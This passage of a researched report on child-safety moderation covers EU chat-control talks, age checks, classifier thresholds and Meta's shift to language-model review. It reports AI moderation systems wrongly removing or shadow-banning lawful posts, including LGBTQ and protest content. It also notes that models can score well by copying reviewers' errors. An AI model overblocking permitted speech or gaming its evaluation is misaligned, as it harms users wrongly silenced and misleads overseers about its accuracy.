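| Parliament | Individual suspects' | Known images | A judge |

The governments disagree about which kinds of detection to allow. A leaked German diplomatic cable, summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), lists at least nine countries that want all three. Others would leave out grooming detection, and some want to detect only known images. France and Hungary insist on including grooming detection. Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 child sexual abuse videos on TikTok, but if those videos were public, TikTok didn't need this exemption to look for them.

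The Commission has also changed its position. In December 2025, Paulic reported in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* that Home Affairs Commissioner Magnus Brunner was disappointed with the Council's purely voluntary approach and preferred Parliament's. A year later, the Commission was backing the Council's plan to make voluntary scanning permanent.

Parliament's approach would make scanning more accurate by limiting it to suspects, whose uploads are more likely to be abusive. If software detects 90% of abusive uploads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and one in 100,000 ordinary uploads is abusive, only about 0.9% of the uploads it flags will be abusive. If a judge limited the same software to suspects, and one in 100 of their uploads were abusive, that figure would be about 90%. But the software would then miss abusers whom nobody suspects, and finding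 them is much of the case for scanning. Limiting the search to known images would also reduce errors, but it would miss new pictures, in which a child may still be in danger.

Child-protection groups therefore reject both limits. A coalition quoted by the children's rights network Eurochild wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation argues that hash matching, which detects known images, works and preserves privacy. That argument is fairly convincing, but it doesn't extend to software that interprets conversations.

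Many privacy and security scientists object to any scanning of people who are not under suspicion. In 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter against a draft EU law that would have required scanning for images and links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* lists their concerns as encryption, indiscriminate surveillance and accuracy. The EU Council later dropped compulsory scanning, which addressed part of their complaint. Nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter in December 2026, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), written by a campaigner against the law.

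The German Bar Association objects on legal grounds. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, says that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because it is voluntary for the companies. Users have no choice about it. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, expects courts to strike down any law that allows such surveillance. *Streit um Chatkontrolle* (Rath, 2026) reports that an almost forgotten German lawsuit against the scanning of unencrypted messages could now succeed. The July regulation lifts the ePrivacy ban but states that it doesn't provide a legal ground for processing the data, so companies still have to find one in general data protection law.

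### The talks in December 2026

Negotiators failed to agree on private chats at their sixth meeting, on 29 September (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The Council's Irish presidency said afterwards that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), some governments might accept weaker safeguards, such as search plans and checks after the event, provided these didn't delay voluntary scanning.

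By early December, there was still no deal. National ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a newly leaked presidency proposal to combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. The proposal would also delete the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, although the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out.

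If the talks fail, the temporary regulation stays in force until April 2028. That gives the Council less reason to compromise than it would have had during the gap, because the voluntary scanning it wants is already legal.

### Age checks and teenage filters

Lawmakers can also protect children by limiting what they see. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, such as identity documents, credit cards or software that estimates age from a face. Platforms that allow content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must also prevent children from seeing it. Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring major social platforms to stop under-16s from having accounts.

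Age estimation also requires a threshold. For example, a platform might use software whose estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three years. The platform could admit anyone the software estimates to be at least 18, or ask for identification from everyone it estimates to be under 25.

| Minimum estimated age | 17-year-olds wrongly admitted | 20-year-olds sent to a second check |
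|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% |

A company that faces a large fine for admitting children will choose something close to the second row. Most 20-year-olds can then show a passport. This is inconvenient, but it is worse for a trans woman whose passport has her old name and photograph, or for a gay man who fears a leak that links his identity to the sites he visits.

The effect on LGBTQ teenagers depends on what the platform puts behind the age check. The British Act defines pornography as material produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal, which leaves out sex education and coming-out stories. But a platform runs little legal risk if it hides too much from teenagers, and may be fined millions if it shows them pornography. The threshold rule predicts that it will hide doubtful material, and a classifier may give uncertain scores to much of what LGBTQ teenagers look for.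 Even without such a law, Instagram's filter hid ordinary LGBTQ hashtags from teenagers for months.

The teenagers also have little chance of correcting the mistake. The Digital Services Act gives users a right to an explanation when their posts are restricted, but a 15-year-old who searches for a word and gets a blank page has no equivalent right. Methods that rely on a parent's approval don't help someone who hasn't come out at home.

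Child-safety advocates can fairly reply that LGBTQ teenagers need protection at least as much as other teenagers do, and that a platform that knows who is under 18 can stop adult strangers from messaging them without hiding any hashtags. Restrictions on contact between adults and children are therefore much easier to justify than filters on words such as "gay". The Australian approach is harder to reconcile with the needs of isolated teenagers, because a 15-year-old loses his account, and any friends he made through it, even if the filters work perfectly.

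## Which changes reduce wrongful removals without missing more exploitation?

Fines and legal deadlines mostly change how readily a platform removes posts, so they tend to reduce either wrongful removals or missed exploitation while increasing the other. To reduce both, a platform needs better evidence about each post, or rules that software and moderators can apply correctly more often.

### Two thresholds and a reviewer

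Suppose users publish a million posts, 1,000 of which advertise sexual exploitation, and a classifier scores them all.

| Score | Exploitative posts | Lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.60–0.80 | 150 | 1,400 |
| Below 0.60 | 150 | 997,000 |

The platform currently removes every post scoring above 0.80. It could raise or lower that threshold. It could instead set two thresholds, removing posts above 0.95 automatically and sending those between 0.60 and 0.95 to reviewers, who judge 90% of them correctly.

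| Policy | Lawful posts removed | Exploitative posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.95 | 100 | 500 |
| Remove above 0.80 (current) | 600 | 300 |
| Remove above 0.60 | 2,000 | 150 |
| Remove above 0.95, review 0.60–0.95 | 290 | 185 |

Moving the single threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The review step reduces both, because reviewers can check the caption, the profile and the account's history, which the classifier never received. But they have 2,250 posts to check, and if they were rushed and judged only 70% of them correctly, the platform would remove 670 lawful posts, more than it does now, and miss 255 exploitative ones.

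Moving a threshold can still be sensible. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents the removal of 500 lawful posts but leaves up 200 more posts that break the rules. Many people would accept that trade-off for adult nudity, but hardly anyone would for child abuse material.

It is often unclear whether a platform has become more accurate or just removes less. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce over-enforcement. A platform that removed 75% fewer posts at the same precision would also make 75% fewer wrongful removals. Social Media Today argued that Meta had achieved its reduction by letting more potentially harmful content through. Prohibited nudity did take up a larger share of views on both Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributed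 this largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, but both explanations could be partly right.

### Meta's move to language models

The largest recent change is Meta's use of language models to apply a written policy to each post. Meta (2026) reported in March that, in early tests, its new AI systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60%. Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026.

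If Meta's test results are right, this is a real improvement and not just a different threshold. But whether they show fewer wrongful removals depends on what Meta counted as a mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test posts break the rule. Human reviewers catch 120 of these, miss 180 and wrongly remove 20 lawful posts, making 200 mistakes. A model that catches 240, misses 60 and also wrongly removes 20 lawful posts makes 80 mistakes. It catches twice as many violating posts and makes 60% fewer mistakes, but wrongful removals don't fall.

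Meta probably meant wrongful removals, because it adds on a companion page that the result protects "more people from wrongful enforcement". But neither announcement defines a mistake or gives the number of posts tested.

Meta evaluates each model by comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers follow guidance that treats a fundraising link as an offer of sex, a model can score well by making the same mistake. Meta also trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Those decisions include wrongful removals, which a model could learn to repeat.

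Meta says it evaluates the systems for fairness and bias, but its March announcements contain no results for separate groups, so a group could have gained nothing even if results improved on average.

Meta later reported smaller gains, with 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and 10% more violations caught. These figures seem to cover content rules in general, so they don't contradict the result for solicitation. Some employees have warned that the rollout is too fast and has too little oversight. According to one insider in the Financial Times report, cited by The Decoder, the models still remove or shadow-ban harmless posts.

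Users object mainly to the loss of human appeals. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its fraud rules, Constantin reports. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Meta says its older tools had banned the accounts in question. The new models may therefore not have made the original mistake, but that doesn't explain why the appeal failed to correct it.

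Software can also fail suddenly and everywhere at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta didn't link the bug to language models, but the failure is a good reason to introduce such models gradually and keep enough staff to take over when one fails.

### Less nudity on Facebook

Prohibited adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. If these figures are accurate, people saw about 30% less of this content. Meta credits language models with closing "enforcement gaps".

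Figures for how much prohibited nudity remains on a platform don't show how many lawful posts it removed. A platform could eliminate prohibited nudity by deleting every photograph of a human body, including the lawful ones. Meta's overall precision doesn't show how many lawful posts were removed as nudity either, because it covers everything from spam to threats. If Meta's precision for nudity alone stayed at 90% while it removed 30% more nudity, it would also have wrongly removed 30% more lawful posts.

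The fall is uncertain because Meta changed its method. It said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, so the figures before and after the fall may not be comparable. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributed an earlier fall on both platforms to adjustments to detection technology, but the measured share rose again in 2025, largely because of the labelling changes.

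Meta reported no similar fall on Instagram, the platform at the centre of most complaints from dancers, sex educators and queer performers.

### Narrower rules

When Meta announced looser rules in January 2025, mainly on misinformation, EFF hoped it would also review how it moderates LGBTQ+ speech and sex work. But Meta said in March 2026 that its move to AI wouldn't change its Community Standards, so a more accurate model will enforce an overly broad rule more thoroughly.

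The Oversight Board proposed three reforms in its 2023 decision on the US couple's chest-surgery posts:

- Meta should set clear criteria for nudity that don't discriminate by sex or gender, after assessing the effects on human rights.
- It should publish more detail about what it removes as sexual solicitation.
- It should revise its internal guidance for moderators to match the public rule on solicitation.

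The nudity rule causes mistakes because it is complex. It treats female and male nipples differently, so moderators must quickly judge a stranger's sex from a picture. Meta's internal guidance included at least 18 further factors about nipples and the exceptions to the rule, and moderators sometimes had to assess how much scarring was visible. Meta told the Board that the couple's posts would have been acceptable even with uncovered nipples, because the captions and hashtags made the transgender context clear. A moderator who looked only at the photographs couldn't have known that. Moderators would probably make fewer mistakes with a simpler rule.

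Meta's main objection to relaxing its broad nudity rule is that the rule keeps out intimate images shared without consent and images of minors. This concern is serious because hash databases of intimate images help only people who know that a picture exists, and many victims find out late. Allowing all adult nudity would therefore probably save lawful posts from removal but harm some victims. A narrower change, such as allowing bare chests in non-sexual pictures whatever the person's gender, should do much less harm.

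The Board also asked Meta to examine whether the nudity rule protects people from non-consensual sharing. Meta could compare a sample of the nudity it removes with images that victims have reported. A high overlap would greatly strengthen Meta's case for the rule, though images that no victim has reported may also have been shared without consent.

Reforming the solicitation guidance involves less of a trade-off, and Meta has already promised to do it. Medical fundraiser links and photographer credits don't offer anything sexual, so if moderators stopped treating them as solicitation, they would restore lawful posts and leave up very little exploitation.

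Platforms could separate exploitation from adult solicitation in their review queues, penalties and statistics. Suppose a dancer breaks the rules four times by advertising a legal striptease. Under a separate solicitation rule, the platform could hide those posts from minors without treating the dancer as a suspected trafficker. It could still suspend an account for one confirmed case of selling a child. Many escort advertisements would remain ambiguous, and FOSTA gives US platforms a strong reason to keep banning them, but the law doesn't require platforms to put dancers, sex educators and traffickers in the same category.

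Meta could also keep removing family photographs that show child nudity without recording a child exploitation violation against the parents who post them. Meta says it removes non-sexualised child nudity to reduce the chance that other people will abuse the pictures. This is a reason to take down a bath-time photo, but not to accuse the parent who posted it. Meta could explain the risk to the parent when it removes the photo.

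### Matching the penalty to the evidence

Platforms can make the consequences depend on how strong the evidence is. The table shows one possible scheme.

| Evidence | First step | Before a ban or police report |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a confirmed CSAM hash | Block the file at once | A person checks the file and looks for signs of a stolen account |
| High score from a CSAM classifier | Hide the file and review it urgently | Two people confirm it independently |
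| High score for adult nudity or solicitation | Leave the post up, or show it only to adults, until review | A ban only after repeated, confirmed violations |
| Suspicious contact with children | Limit messages to teenagers | A person reviews the pattern and any messages the platform can lawfully read |

Platforms should act faster on hash matches because people have already judged the original image. Wrongly blocking one file does little harm, but a mistaken police report is hard to undo, and even a perfect match doesn't prove that the account's owner uploaded the file.

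Meta may already have some of the technology it needs for that last check. In its early tests, AI prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless alone. Running the same check before banning someone for child exploitation might spare people like Athenia Rodney, whose accounts hackers had seized.

Meta can also arrange human review quickly when the stakes are high enough. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or risk a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Wallace reports that Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors told the court that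 Meta still hadn't fully complied with its rulings.

Two campaigns involve far fewer accounts than all those accused of child exploitation, but reviewing every accused account need not be prohibitively expensive. If a platform were about to ban 5,000 accounts a day and each took 20 minutes to check, it would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, could afford that many.

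Human review isn't enough if the reviewer has only the material the software analysed. Google's moderators couldn't tell from the pictures alone that Mark had taken them to send to a doctor. A platform could suspend an account temporarily, ask the owner for an explanation, and keep the data until a different reviewer has considered the answer. It should still report an apparent emergency immediately, because a child's safety matters more than sparing an adult an unnecessary investigation.

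### Checking results by group

A platform has to compare results between groups to learn whether a reform helps the users most harmed by wrongful removals. But a list of gay users or sex workers would be dangerous to them if it leaked or if a hostile government demanded it.

Auditors could compare wrongful removals by the subject of the post, which would not require knowing which users are trans. With users' consent, they could collect 2,000 permitted posts on each of several subjects, such as breastfeeding, chest surgery, pole dancing and sex education, plus 2,000 ordinary holiday pictures. They would test every new model on the whole collection before release. If a model removed 20 holiday pictures and 60 posts about chest surgery, its error rate would be 1% for holiday pictures and 3% for chest surgery. Testing on a second collection, made up of confirmed violations, would show whether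 fixing that gap had made the model miss more of them.

Some users may lose posts because hostile people report them or because of whom they follow. A set of test posts includes neither factor, so it would not detect these losses. Independent researchers could study such losses by tracking volunteers' posts, without the platform needing to know the volunteers' gender or occupation.

Members of the affected groups can help decide what to test. In the workshop that Pranav and colleagues held with queer participants, the group discussing sexual-content moderation considered defining "sexually explicit" the most consequential stage. An audit that accepts the platform's definition would miss problems with it. The group also wanted a way for community members to report incorrect flags and get timely responses. The researchers didn't run a technical audit of the same systems, so they can't show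 that community audits find harms that technical ones miss.

Outside researchers also need data. Meta has replaced CrowdTangle, its older tool for following public posts, with the Meta Content Library. The Oversight Board made two recommendations about the change and set a test for each. Meta should admit at least 75% of CrowdTangle's former users within three weeks of applying, and at least 75% of researchers in a representative survey should say that the new tool lets them reasonably continue or carry out their work. Meta closed both recommendations as partly implemented. It refused to share the list of former users, citing privacy, and its update includes no survey result.

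Turner (2026) says in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta has continued to expand access to the library. But the library is meant to cover public content circulating on Meta's platforms, so it is unlikely to help much with posts that Meta has removed. To study removed posts, researchers need a random sample of removals, the reason for each, and a way to examine the content without exposing the people in it.

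### User controls and volunteer moderators

Platforms could let adults choose how much nudity they see. Someone who dislikes nudity could then avoid a life drawing without the platform removing it for everyone. This works for content that is a problem only for unwilling viewers, but not for CSAM or intimate images shared without consent, which harm the person pictured even if no viewer objects.

A content setting can hide legitimate posts if its categories are too broad. Instagram's sensitive content filter hid ordinary LGBTQ hashtags, and Tumblr's Safe Mode hid whole blogs. A platform could avoid some of this with separate settings for nudity, sexual activity and medical images. None of these should cover words for sexual orientation or gender. The platform should also tell users when a default setting hides their posts, since few people change the defaults.

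Volunteer moderators can supply context that a central review team lacks. Moderators of a breastfeeding group know why its members post bare breasts, and moderators of a drag forum will recognise a reclaimed slur. But volunteers have their own prejudices, and some people in Haimson and colleagues' survey blamed volunteers for removals. Volunteers also can't verify a stranger's age or consent, and no platform should rely on them to view suspected child abuse.

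There is little evidence that community moderation reduces both wrongful removals and missed exploitation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation quoted by Wallace, found that platforms have disclosed little about how their crowdsourced and automated systems work or how they test them. Its report was about elections, but the same lack of evidence makes it risky to replace central review of exploitation with volunteers. Volunteers are better suited to deciding borderline questions about lawful content, while a central team still handles abuse reports.

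### Detection based on behaviour

A platform can also judge adults by their behaviour instead of by how their bodies look or which words they use. This should wrongly flag fewer marginalised users, since a pole dancer who never messages children shows none of the behaviour such a system is meant to detect. It can also work when a service encrypts messages, as long as the service can see who contacts whom and who blocks whom.

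Suppose a platform has ten million adult users, of whom 2,000 are trying to groom children.

| Behaviour in one week | Groomers flagged | Other adults flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages more than 20 unfamiliar teenagers | 1,600 | 5,000 | 24% |
| Same, and most of the teenagers block or ignore the adult | 1,200 | 100 | 92% |

The first signal flags 80% of the groomers, but most of the adults it flags are innocent. They might be coaches, teachers or volunteers at an LGBTQ youth helpline. Requiring the second signal as well removes nearly all of these innocent adults, but the share of groomers found falls to 60%. The platform could stop all 6,600 adults flagged by the first signal from messaging unfamiliar teenagers, and send only the 1,300 who show both signals to reviewers. The restriction would affect a coach very little but a helpline volunteer much more, so the platform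 would need a way to verify youth organisations without making the teenagers identify themselves.

These numbers are invented, and there is little public evidence on how often real systems restrict the wrong adults. A case from outside child safety shows how such systems can go wrong. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. The organisers said that the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events and that its administrators were locked out for several hours.

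Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, its spokesman Andy Stone said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted on the account. Under either explanation, the software reacted to unusual activity without establishing that anyone was doing harm. A queer festival selling tickets could produce a similar burst on its opening day. A platform worried about automated reading can slow down the tool and leave the festival's page up while someone checks.
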